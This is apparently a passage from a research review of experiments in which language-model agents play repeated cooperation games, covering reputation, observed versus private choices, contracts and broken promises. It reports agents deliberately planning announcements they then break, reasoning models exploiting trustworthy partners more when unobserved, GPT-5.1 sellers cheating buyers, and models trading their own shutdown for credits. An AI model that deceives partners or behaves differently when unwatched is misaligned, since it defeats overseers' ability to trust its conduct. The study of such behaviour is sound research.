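No agent has a record in the first round, so none yet has a reason to distrust another. With changing partners, the models other than Gemini still free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often did so even when they knew they would keep the same partner.

Later, agents did use the records, but mainly as a reason to defect. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, even though a partner who has just cooperated should get better treatment than an unknown one.

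That last comparison is confounded because partners have no history only in round one, so it also compares the first round with all later rounds, when an agent may already have been cheated several times. A partner who cooperated last round may also have defected the round before. Whatever the cause, an agent that cooperates can expect little reward for it, which lowers the value of a good reputation for everyone. Jung and colleagues found a more normal pattern with a simple public score, with agents cooperating more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones.

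### More future, less cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs and a three-round record, a defection gains 1 point and has an expected loss of q(δ + δ² + δ³), where q is the chance of a response. An agent that puts q at 55% should therefore defect at δ = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.84, and cooperate at δ = 0.9, where it is 1.34. Agents will differ in their guesses about q, but whatever those guesses are, raising δ should not reduce cooperation.

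In this game, the average payoff equals 1 plus the share of cooperative choices, so readers can calculate cooperation rates from the published payoffs.

| δ | q needed for cooperation to pay | Cooperation, simple record | Cooperation, fuller record | Cooperation, same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 54% | 47% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 32% | 41% | 84% |

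As the future got longer, cooperation fell by 22 percentage points with the simple record, fell and then partly recovered with the fuller record, and hardly changed with a fixed partner.

Part of the fall may come from the averages giving less weight to later rounds. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the average at δ = 0.7 but no more than about a third at δ = 0.9. If agents start out fairly cooperative and cooperate less as bad records accumulate, a lower δ will produce a higher average even if δ has no effect on their behavior. That would make the result less strange, but ignoring the length of the future is still neglect, and none of the three columns shows the steady rise that calibrated agents should produce.

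### When indifference looks like generosity

An agent can also ignore the future and always cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds, either with one fixed partner or with a partner they were told would keep changing. They compared the results with those of people who played under both conditions in an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues.

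| Player | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

Falcon, another of the five models, cooperated more than 87% of the time with both fixed and shuffled partners, and Llama 3.1 cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one. Only Gemma cooperated less with shuffled partners, as humans do, and the drop was small.

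Qwen cooperated every time in the fixed-partner games and earned 300 points, compared with an average of 212 for the humans. This doesn't show that it understands the value of a long relationship, because it also cooperated every time with shuffled partners, where a good reputation brought no benefit. The partner in those games had no memory and so could not respond to anything Qwen had done, which makes q zero. The partner cooperated in all 100 rounds, and since defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 3, Qwen would have earned 400 by always defecting.

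Qwen's choices didn't depend on whether the partner would return, so it was neither investing in a reputation nor overweighting one. This behavior looks like generosity when cooperation happens to be wise, but an opponent who noticed it could exploit Qwen indefinitely.

Gao and Raffo's experiment was small, with only one run of each model per condition. The agent got a history of play only in the fixed condition, so the prompts differed in more than whether the partner stayed the same. The prompt also asked the model to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. The 22-point rise for Phi could easily be due to chance or the missing history. Neither explains Qwen's identical 100% scores as easily.

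The agents made opposite mistakes in the two experiments. In *CoopEval*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma roughly halved when partners changed, even though visible records could have sustained it. Cooperation mostly stayed high in Gao and Raffo's games, where there was no record to sustain it.

### Sellers that buyers don't punish

Reputation should matter most in markets where buyers can't judge what they are buying. A car owner told that the engine needs a major repair, for example, usually has to trust the mechanic. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1.

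In each of 16 rounds, every buyer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. Buyers gained 10 if the treatment worked, or could stay out of the market and take 1.6. In half the markets, sellers kept the same label throughout, so buyers could remember which sellers had let them down. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Buyers saw only their own past dealings.

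The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment for a big problem. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Sellers | Buyers can't recognize sellers | Buyers can recognize sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
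| GPT-5.1, told to maximize the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The goal in the prompt had a very large effect on cheating, while letting buyers recognize sellers had a small one. Although GPT-5.1 with no stated goal cheated more than people did, its cheating fell by about as much as theirs when buyers could recognize sellers.

It's also doubtful that the selfish sellers made a mistake. All the agents knew there were 16 rounds, so in strict theory reputation should have had no effect. More importantly, the buyers went to whoever was cheap and kept going back to sellers who had left their problems unsolved, so selfish sellers went unpunished. When they could recognize selfish sellers, the four buyers together earned an average of 55 over the whole game, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

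An honest reputation was worth almost nothing to a seller at those prices. Buyers paid selfish sellers about 4.1 on average, and treating every problem properly costs 4 on average, so an honest seller would have made about 0.1 per sale and a cheat about 2.1. A seller could therefore respond perfectly to incentives and still cheat every buyer. The neglect is mostly on the buyers' side, because they had the sellers' records and chose by price.

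### Earlier experiments with generations of agents

In 2024, researchers had already seen large differences between models. Vallinder and Hughes designed a donor game to isolate indirect reciprocity. Agents wrote a strategy before playing. After each game, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

Donations grew over the generations among agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grew only slightly among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened by donating 20% of the agent's resources, while one from the tenth opened with 6%. A Claude strategy from the tenth generation opened with 62%, then based later donations mostly on what the recipient had given, and reduced them for recipients who had given very little.

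Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group ends up in mutual defection unless its initial generosity is above some threshold. Five runs can't establish that, because even if opening donations had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful runs had the three highest opening donations.

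Vallinder and Hughes's results also conflict with *CoopEval* on how much history agents should see. When they shortened the record from three steps of history to one, cooperation grew less with Claude and stopped growing with Gemini. Their record was a short chain of sentences about who gave what to whom, which is much easier to follow than the records in the later *CoopEval* experiment.

### Is defection a reasonable response to bad company?

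An agent that expects others to defect should defect too, so defection doesn't by itself show that the agent neglects reputation. *CoopEval* gives this defense some support. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning. When partners changed, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended. Many also considered how a choice might influence later play.

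The payoffs also support this view, since a good reputation didn't raise a model's score among these agents. In the public goods game, only the Gemini models mostly avoided free-riding in the first round. With the fuller record, Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.95 points a round, less than the 1 point that constant defection guarantees. Qwen, which contributed much less readily at the start, averaged 1.15.

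However, the defense works better for individual agents than for the group. Cooperation earned little because too few agents rewarded it. The defense also doesn't explain the first round of the traveler's dilemma very well, since an agent would have to put the chance of a response below 17% before seeing any other agent act. And if pessimism were the only cause, the prospect of more rounds should have overcome it in at least some agents.

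The best evidence that models can do better comes from Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. They used a donor game in which no two agents meet twice, and instructed each agent to pursue its own long-term interest. Each recipient could post a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Without messages, nobody else could learn what a donor had done, and all four reasoning models defected every time.

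| Reasoning model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

These agents cooperated mainly when a reputation could benefit them. They mostly defected in games with a known last round, even with gossip, and they generally cooperated more when Zhu and colleagues gave future payoffs more weight. The formula predicts this pattern, which is the opposite of what *CoopEval* found with simple records.

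Several things could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues normally set the weight on the next round at 0.99, compared with a 0.8 chance of another round in *CoopEval*. Each of their communities ran on a single model, so agents didn't face a mixture of cooperators and free riders. Agents also reflected on their long-term interest before choosing. The messages probably mattered too, because agents who see a public scolding learn that the community disapproves of defection and may act on it, which raises q. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply.

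Some of the agents neglected reputation even with gossip. In their written reflections, agents that defected focused on what they would immediately lose by giving and on the fact that the recipient could never repay them. They overlooked the possibility that someone else would repay them.

### Are the records too hard to read?

The fuller records in *CoopEval* are awkward. In one printed example, an agent about to play a single opponent gets a nested list of 14 entries that describe only six different games, one of which appears four times. A model might well lose track of which players deserved cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing two rounds of history instead of three raised cooperation from 41% to 49% with simple records and from 36% to 54% with fuller ones.

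In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games with fixed partners for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, though length alone is probably not the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

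Liu and colleagues then replaced the history with invented records of cooperation of the same length, and much of the lost cooperation came back. So the agents could cope with a long prompt, but a long list of old defections hurt cooperation because it kept one early lapse in view for dozens of rounds and made it harder for the players to start again.

How a model reasons about its history also matters. In the ten combinations where cooperation survived, the written reasoning contained more language about long-term consequences. Liu and colleagues trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With the longest history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including three it hadn't trained on. Almost all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather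 than to think ahead. Telling the two apart would require a game in which defection is the better long-term choice.

Liu and colleagues' games had fixed partners, so they show how agents respond to a shared past, not to a stranger's reputation. They also make it less likely that trouble parsing the history explains the results with *CoopEval*'s simple records, because agents in the games typically cooperated most when they saw five rounds or fewer, and the simple records covered three.

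### Selfish instructions and weak models

Cooperating can earn the most points in a repeated game, so telling a model to maximize its points doesn't tell it to ignore its reputation. *CoopEval* used the same instruction in all its arrangements, so the instruction can't explain why models cooperated so much less with changing partners than with fixed ones. Removing the instruction might raise cooperation, but an agent that cooperates because it is agreeable isn't necessarily thinking about who will learn what it did.

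Some of this evidence is more open than the rest to the objection that the models were old or small. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gao and Raffo's small models behaved much like those earlier ones, and their results are weak evidence about larger systems. *CoopEval* did include large models from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though with reasoning set to low. In one-shot games, its newer models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games. Newer models no longer seem to cooperate by default, so their cooperation depends more on whether they can work out when it benefits them.

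### What contracts and mediators achieved

The same six models cooperated far more when they didn't have to guess how strangers would react. In one version of *CoopEval*, players could sign a *contract* that attached payments to actions. For example, if anyone who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma receives 2 points from the other player, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other does, and defecting earns 1. Even a completely selfish player who ignores the future should then cooperate.

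In another version, players could hand their move to a *mediator* that follows a published plan. A good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and only 1 by defecting without delegating.

The models designed these arrangements themselves. Each player proposed one, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal. On a scale where full cooperation is 1, contracts scored 0.801 and mediators scored 0.695, compared with 0.321 for changing partners with simple records. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

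Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Agents then cooperated almost fully when they had contracts or mediators, or played repeatedly with a fixed partner. The simulation couldn't be run for repeated play with changing partners, so nobody knows whether competition would lead agents to look after their reputations or drive out the ones that do.

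The high scores with contracts rule out the idea that these models defect regardless of incentives. Under the same instruction to maximize its points, GPT-5.2 scored 0.831 with contracts and 0.325 with changing partners and simple records. The scores don't show that the models understood contracts better than reputations, because a contract changes the payoffs and someone enforces it, whereas the value of a reputation depends entirely on how later partners respond to it.

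## The case that the effect of being watched depends on the model

Payne's leaders and the agents in *CoopEval* played different games under different instructions, which may be why one group seems to give reputation too much weight and the other too little. Neither experiment changed only whether others would see a choice. A third position, based on experiments that come closer to isolating that factor, is that models share no common bias, because some change their behavior when others will see it and some hardly change.

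### Small models, recorded and anonymous

Jung and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. Three were *reasoning models* (Qwen3, Olmo 3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other two, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, were *instruction-tuned* models, which answer more directly.

In each single-round trial, the opponent had a public score between −5 and +5. Half of the 1,000 main trials used the public prompt described earlier, and half used the anonymous one.

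| Difference in cooperation rate | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Public minus private | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| High-scoring minus low-scoring opponent | 0.532 | 0.372 |

The reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often in public than in private, and the gap appeared at most opponent scores. The instruction-tuned models' gap of 4 points may be due to chance, since at some scores they cooperated more in private. In private, the reasoning models also sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners when doing so couldn't hurt their own record.

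These are group averages, and models within a group differ. Qwen3 and Olmo are both reasoning models, but in a separate test, Qwen3 responded very differently to generous and exploitative partners, while Olmo responded to both in nearly the same way.

### People with public and private scores

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, made a similar comparison with 80 students in Zurich. In each of 80 periods, a computer paired the students at random and chose one of each pair as the donor. The donor could give up 6 points so that the other student received 15. Each student's score was public for half the experiment, so donors could see how often that student had helped on the last five occasions. The score was private for the other half, so helping couldn't bring any later reward from strangers.

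Donors helped recipients with public scores 74% of the time when the donor's own score was also public and 37% of the time when it was private. That gap is about three times as large as the gap for the reasoning models.

The students also came close to calibrated behavior. The most profitable public score, 4 out of 5, was also the most common. It earned about 2.4 points a period, compared with 1.9 for a perfect score and nothing for a 0. Students helped more often when their score fell below 4 and less often when it rose above 4.

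But the effect of being watched varied a great deal among the students, as it may among models. More than half (43 of 80) at least doubled their rate of helping when their score was public, and 20 of those never helped in private. About a fifth of the students didn't generally help more in public.

### Reading reputations and guarding one's own

Jung's reasoning models responded more than four times as strongly to the opponent's score as to having an audience. But the two effects aren't directly comparable, because going from a very bad score to a very good one is a bigger change than swapping one notice for another. A fairer comparison would measure how many points on the opponent's score have the same effect as having an audience.

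For the reasoning models, cooperation rose by about 0.067 for each point of the opponent's score, so being seen had the same effect as adding about 1.7 points to that score, or a sixth of the scale. For the instruction-tuned models, the equivalent was about a twelfth of the scale. The same calculation from Engelmann and Fischbacher's estimates for the students shows that, when the recipient had a score of 3, making the donor's own score public had the same effect as adding 2.6 points to the recipient's, or about half the scale. Relative to the effect of the other player's reputation, being seen therefore had a much smaller effect on these models than on the students.

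Reputation sustains cooperation only if people both reward good records and try to earn them. Agents like these would reward good records much more than they would try to earn them. They would often pass up the profit that a newcomer would make by behaving well among them.

Larger models also respond to a partner's reputation, but to very different degrees. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) told models before a 20-round prisoner's dilemma that their partner was cooperative, competitive or unknown. After controlling for the other factors they varied, this label explained 66% of the variation in cooperation for GPT-4o, 17% for Claude 3.5, 14% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and under 2% for people in an earlier study. The human figure is low partly because people differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model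 do. That can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and the other two models, which were better at revising their first impression once they saw how the partner played. In a second study with newer models, including GPT-5.2, reputation was still one of the two main influences, along with the partner's strategy.

### Arithmetic that stops at one round

Qwen3's written reasoning suggests why an agent might give little weight to its own record. It sometimes estimated p, the chance that its partner would cooperate, from the moves so far, in addition to making the general comparison of 3p with 4p + 1 described earlier. In round 14 of one game, it put p at one half and calculated that defecting would earn 5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3 points and cooperating 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Defecting therefore looked better, even with 16 rounds left.

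In the public single-round trials, this arithmetic leaves out the value of a better score. Defecting earns p + 1 more points than cooperating, which is between 1 and 2, but leaves the agent's score two points lower. If later opponents respond to scores as the reasoning models did, a score two points higher would make each of them about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate, which is worth roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points to the agent. Cooperating to improve the score therefore earns the agent more points overall only if the score influences at least two to five later opponents.

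The prompt mentioned future opponents but not how many. An agent should have cooperated every time in public if it expected ten of them, and ignored the audience if it expected none. The 0.116 gap is small by human standards, but nobody can say whether it was too small for the situation in the prompt.

Jung and colleagues suspected that reasoning models could take the future into account but didn't do so by default. They tested this on Qwen3 and Llama by adding a reminder that the best strategy for one round "may not necessarily lead to the highest total score". The agents played 30-round games against programmed partners. Some were generous, and others were *extortionate*, meaning they cooperated just often enough to keep the agent cooperating while earning more than it did.

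| | Extra cooperation with generous partners, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 53 points | 80 points |
| Llama 3.1 | −12 points | −10 points |

The reminder helped Qwen3 keep cooperating with generous partners but made almost no difference to Llama. One of the paper's summary tables makes the improvement look larger than it was, because it compares the average of all three reasoning models without the reminder (29 points) with Qwen3 alone with the reminder.

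Jung and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the reminder is about future reputations. The reminder doesn't mention reputation, and they didn't use it in the trials that varied the audience. The result shows that one sentence can get a small reasoning model to consider later rounds with a fixed partner. The same sentence might also lead the model to protect its reputation among strangers, but that would need a separate test.

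### Agents that pay for their own upkeep

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied three much more capable models: OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3. Their prompt describes an invented platform where each running copy of a model has a balance of credits. Each copy pays 10 credits per round for computing power, and the platform permanently shuts down any copy whose balance falls below zero. Credits also work like money, and each is worth about a dollar.

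In each trial, the model chooses between two packages of work that determine its own pay and another model's. To measure how much the chooser values the other model's credits, Perrault and Wilder offer one package that pays only the other model, 40 credits, and one that pays only the chooser. They vary the chooser's pay until it picks each package half the time. If that happens at 20 credits, the chooser treats a credit for the other model as worth half a credit of its own, and its *exchange rate* is 0.5. A rate of 1 means it values the other model's credits as much as its own.

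In other menus, a model's survival is at stake. In one, a chooser with 9 credits can take 1 more and survive, or take nothing and let the other model have 10,000. In a second, the other model has 9 credits, and the chooser can give it the 1 it needs to survive or take 100 for itself.

The last kind of menu pays both models the same and varies the work. GPT Sol 5.6, for example, tends to choose data annotation over tutoring, even for fewer credits, so it makes a sacrifice when it accepts some tutoring to let the other model do more annotation. Using tasks as rewards assumes that models prefer some tasks to others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence from twenty models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose.

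The prompt also describes the other model in one of seven ways, for example as the chooser's "own continuation", a copy with a different history, or an unrelated model that spends its spare credits on video games.

Perrault and Wilder ran all of these experiments in three settings. In the baseline, the prompt states that the other model will not receive the chooser's decision. In the public setting, it states that everyone's choices are visible, including to models the chooser meets later. In the third setting, *repeated evaluation*, the prompt describes a simulation that runs many times as part of training and rewards each model for the credits it accumulates.

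| Choice | GPT Sol 5.6 | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on the other's credits | Higher in public | Higher in public for models less like itself | Equal to its own in nearly all cases, with little change in public |
| Giving up preferred tasks | More in public | More in public for models less like itself | Nearly always, with little change in public |
| Letting the other model shut down | No less willing in public | About the same in public | Usually refuses, with little change in public |

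GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 behaved like agents that expect a good record to be useful. Claude Fable 5.1 was already so cooperative in the baseline that having an audience made little difference. It accepted its own shutdown to benefit the other model. Fable was less cooperative mainly with the model that spent its credits on video games, which it was more willing to let shut down.

Being watched changed only some of GPT Sol 5.6's choices, in a pattern that partly fits a concern for reputation. It didn't make the model more willing to sacrifice itself, which makes sense because a model that is about to shut down has no use for a good reputation. More surprisingly, being watched didn't make it less willing to let another model shut down, though that seems likely to damage its reputation more than keeping a few credits would. The 100 credits on offer may explain this, since they would pay for ten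 rounds of upkeep.

### From a difference in behavior to a motive

Perrault and Wilder ask why models cooperate. A model's reasons may be *instrumental*, meaning that it helps because it expects to benefit later, or *other-regarding*, meaning that it values the other model's outcome for its own sake. Both kinds of model will give credits away, so a single gift doesn't show which kind a model is.

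If telling a model that others will see its choice changes only what it can expect in return, and not its concern for the other model, then any extra generosity in public is instrumental. By this reasoning, GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 cooperate partly for the sake of their reputations, while Fable mostly has other reasons.

An absence of change is harder to interpret, because Fable might have ignored the notice or had no room to become more generous. It had little room in the tasks, where it nearly always made the sacrifice anyway, but its exchange rate could have risen above 1. It also responded when the prompt described a repeated evaluation, so it wasn't ignoring all descriptions of its situation. The conclusion about Fable is therefore reasonable, although in these menus a trained habit of being agreeable would look much the same as concern for others.

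Perrault and Wilder use three other comparisons as checks, each with its own assumption.

| What the experimenter changes | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in preferred tasks instead of credits | Giving these up in a one-off choice points to concern for the other | Tasks are less useful than credits for getting something back |
| Describes the other model differently, with the same prospect of a return | A change in behavior points to concern for the other | The new description really makes no practical difference |
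| Describes the other model so that the prospect of a return changes | No change in behavior counts against instrumental motives | Effects on the two motives don't happen to cancel out |

In the second row, the prompts for "your own continuation" and "a fork of you" both describe a copy with the same weights and the same context. Yet GPT Sol 5.6 often gave up its own existence so that a continuation could have 10,000 credits, and almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence of other-regarding motives that depend on how close the other model seems. But a model that regards its continuation as itself could make the same choice out of self-interest, since it would see itself as surviving. Perrault and Wilder recognize that the line between self and other is unclear for models that can be copied, and here that uncertainty makes "other-regarding" a doubtful label.

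Experiments with people also reveal a problem with the assumption behind the public setting. In *Purely hedonic image concerns and audience size*, Manna and Stringhi (2025) had 236 students in Milan decide whether to split €10 equally with a charity or keep €9. In some sessions, two or seven other participants saw each choice next to an anonymous ID. These observers received a fixed payment, couldn't communicate and had no way to reward or punish anyone. The share of equal splits still rose from 42% without observers to 52% with them. The evidence is modest (p = 0.048), and the difference for two observers wasn't statistically significant on its own.

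If an audience that can do nothing makes people more generous, a public–private gap can arise without anyone expecting something in return. The gap in Jung's reasoning models was about as large as the gap among these students. The larger gap in Zurich is more clearly strategic, because students there tended to keep the score that paid best rather than the one that looked best. Perrault and Wilder had no condition with a powerless audience, so their results could have come from a model that simply acts more generously when a prompt mentions onlookers.

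A smaller difficulty is that the public version of their prompt not only adds the notice about future partners but also drops the sentence stating that the current partner won't receive the decision. Some of the extra generosity could therefore be aimed at the current partner model. That would still be instrumental, but it would be a response to one partner rather than to a wider audience.

The models' reasoning offers some independent evidence. Perrault and Wilder used a language model to mark which responses gave reputation or reciprocity as a reason to cooperate, and agreed with it in 90% of the 50 cases they checked. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the extra cooperation in public came from responses that gave such a reason, which makes it less likely that GLM 5.3 was responding automatically to onlookers. For GPT Sol 5.6, they had only summaries of the reasoning,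 and several of its changes in behavior barely showed up in those summaries.

### Taking away the future instead of the audience

Experimenters can also test for strategic cooperation in a known last round, when an agent that cooperated only for later rewards should stop. Affonso (2026) examined this as part of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models in 38 games. The prompts for the ten-round games included the number of rounds.

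| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9, so its sudden stop in the last round looks like a calculated response to the end of the game. It often mentioned trust and reputation in its written reasons until then, but wrote about strategy and defection in the last round. GPT-5 Nano never cooperated enough to have a reputation worth protecting. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round, more often than people usually do when they know the game is ending. Their rate tends to settle between 10% and 20%. Affonso notes that the model may value cooperation for itself or may not apply end-of-game reasoning to these choices.

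This test measures how models treat a single partner rather than an audience of strangers. But as with Claude Fable 5.1, much of Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation remained after the experimenter removed an obvious selfish reason for it.

### What predicts the difference

Whether a model reasons before answering doesn't reliably predict how it responds to being watched. In Zhu and colleagues' donor game, four chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, cooperated in an average of 11% of rounds without gossip and 87% with it, a rise nearly as large as the reasoning models'. Gossip also gave donors information about their recipients, so this is a less direct test of being seen than Jung's. The groups differed more clearly when the game had a known last round, because some chat models, unlike the reasoning models, kept cooperating even though it couldn't benefit them.

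Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. But knowing the developer is still a poor way to predict how the next version will behave. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. These figures describe cooperation in general, but if cooperation can change this much between versions, there is little reason to expect the effect of being watched to stay the same.

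Instructions may matter as much as the model. The baseline prompt in Perrault and Wilder's experiment told models there was "no correct answer". When the repeated-evaluation prompt told them that their own credits were the reward, GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became much less generous, and Fable began to value credits for copies of itself above credits for other models. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often free-rode on strangers in *CoopEval*, where the prompt told it to maximize its own points. Perrault and Wilder expect later models to have more stable dispositions, and present their results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

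## Whether agents keep their public word and whether others punish those who break it

Agents have reason to protect a reputation only if other players keep track of how they behave. Much of the disagreement about model agents is therefore about q, the chance that others find out about an act and respond to it. Payne's leaders acted as though the whole world would punish a retreat, while agents in *CoopEval* often free-rode on strangers as though nobody would respond. Either could be right in its own setting, so it helps to look at experiments that recorded what agents promised, what they did and how others reacted.

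### Planning to break a promise

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents play ten rounds of six different games. At the start of each round, every agent writes a private plan for what it will do and what it will announce. The agents then announce their intended actions in turn, each able to read the earlier announcements, before choosing what to actually do. After everyone sees all the announcements, actions and payoffs, each agent rates the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Those ratings, with a short comment on each player, go into the agent's next planning prompt.

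One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 and pays 1.2 more, because the other four cover the rest. Each diner is therefore tempted to promise to order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

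The table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced, in groups where all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol (a bar that is fun only if under half the group goes) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons (a lake that collapses if the group overfishes) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
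| Volunteer's dilemma (everyone loses 5 unless someone volunteers) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link (rewards depend on the lowest effort) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Each model's rate of deviating from its announcements varied by more than 60 percentage points between games. The abstract's claim that the same model ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deviation is slightly exaggerated, because the 0% rate was Claude's and the 99% rate was Llama's. The models in Payne's nuclear crises, which could also announce any action without being bound to take it, often did not do what they had signaled either.

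Claude's perfect record came in the weakest-link game, where honesty is easiest. If the others are going to put in full effort, the best reply is to do the same, so an agent that has announced full effort has no reason to go back on it.

Judging by the agents' private plans, most of the broken announcements were deliberate. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, about 79% of them followed a plan that already described saying one thing and doing another. In the diner's dilemma, the figure was about 98% or higher for every model. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, at 4.5%. In that game, it usually announced what it had planned, then did something else after reading the other announcements.

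Shi and colleagues caution that a model's written plan may not reflect how it actually chooses. Their prompts also made planned deception more likely. The researchers asked for the intended action and the announcement separately, told the agent to maximize its outcome, and described the final choice as private, although everyone would see it a moment later. They also didn't mention that more rounds would follow, so an agent in the first round had little reason to expect consequences for breaking a promise. In the first round of the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, between 89% and 100% of announcements were false.

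### Learning to be honest about defecting

Some agents quickly began lying less once they had seen who lied. Claude's rate of lying in the diner's dilemma fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, and stayed below 30% after that. Its average payoff remained at 2, which is what diners get when everyone orders the expensive dish, so Claude was still ordering that dish but had mostly stopped claiming it wouldn't.

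In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly every promise at first, but fewer than 10% by the last round. Claude also became more cooperative, while GPT-5.2 did not. The payoffs imply that by the last round Claude was contributing about two of its five tokens and GPT-5.2 almost nothing.

Audience cost theory predicts the drop in empty promises when speakers expect to be penalized for them. The theory also explains why the diners' promises didn't bind them. Ordering the cheap meal would have lost a diner 3.8 points a round, and since everyone was already ordering the expensive one, a diner who broke a promise had no cooperation to lose.

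Agents in all-Llama groups told the opposite lie, announcing that they would order expensive and then ordering cheap almost every time. This gave them the best shared result, about 3 points each. They gave one another an average trust rating of 1.07, close to the minimum. Each agent saw those ratings whenever it planned a round, but the agents almost never retaliated.

### Honest partners who still defect

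Llama did badly in the diner's dilemma when it was the only Llama agent in a group. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, a Llama agent that announced first averaged 0.82 points a round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.62. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

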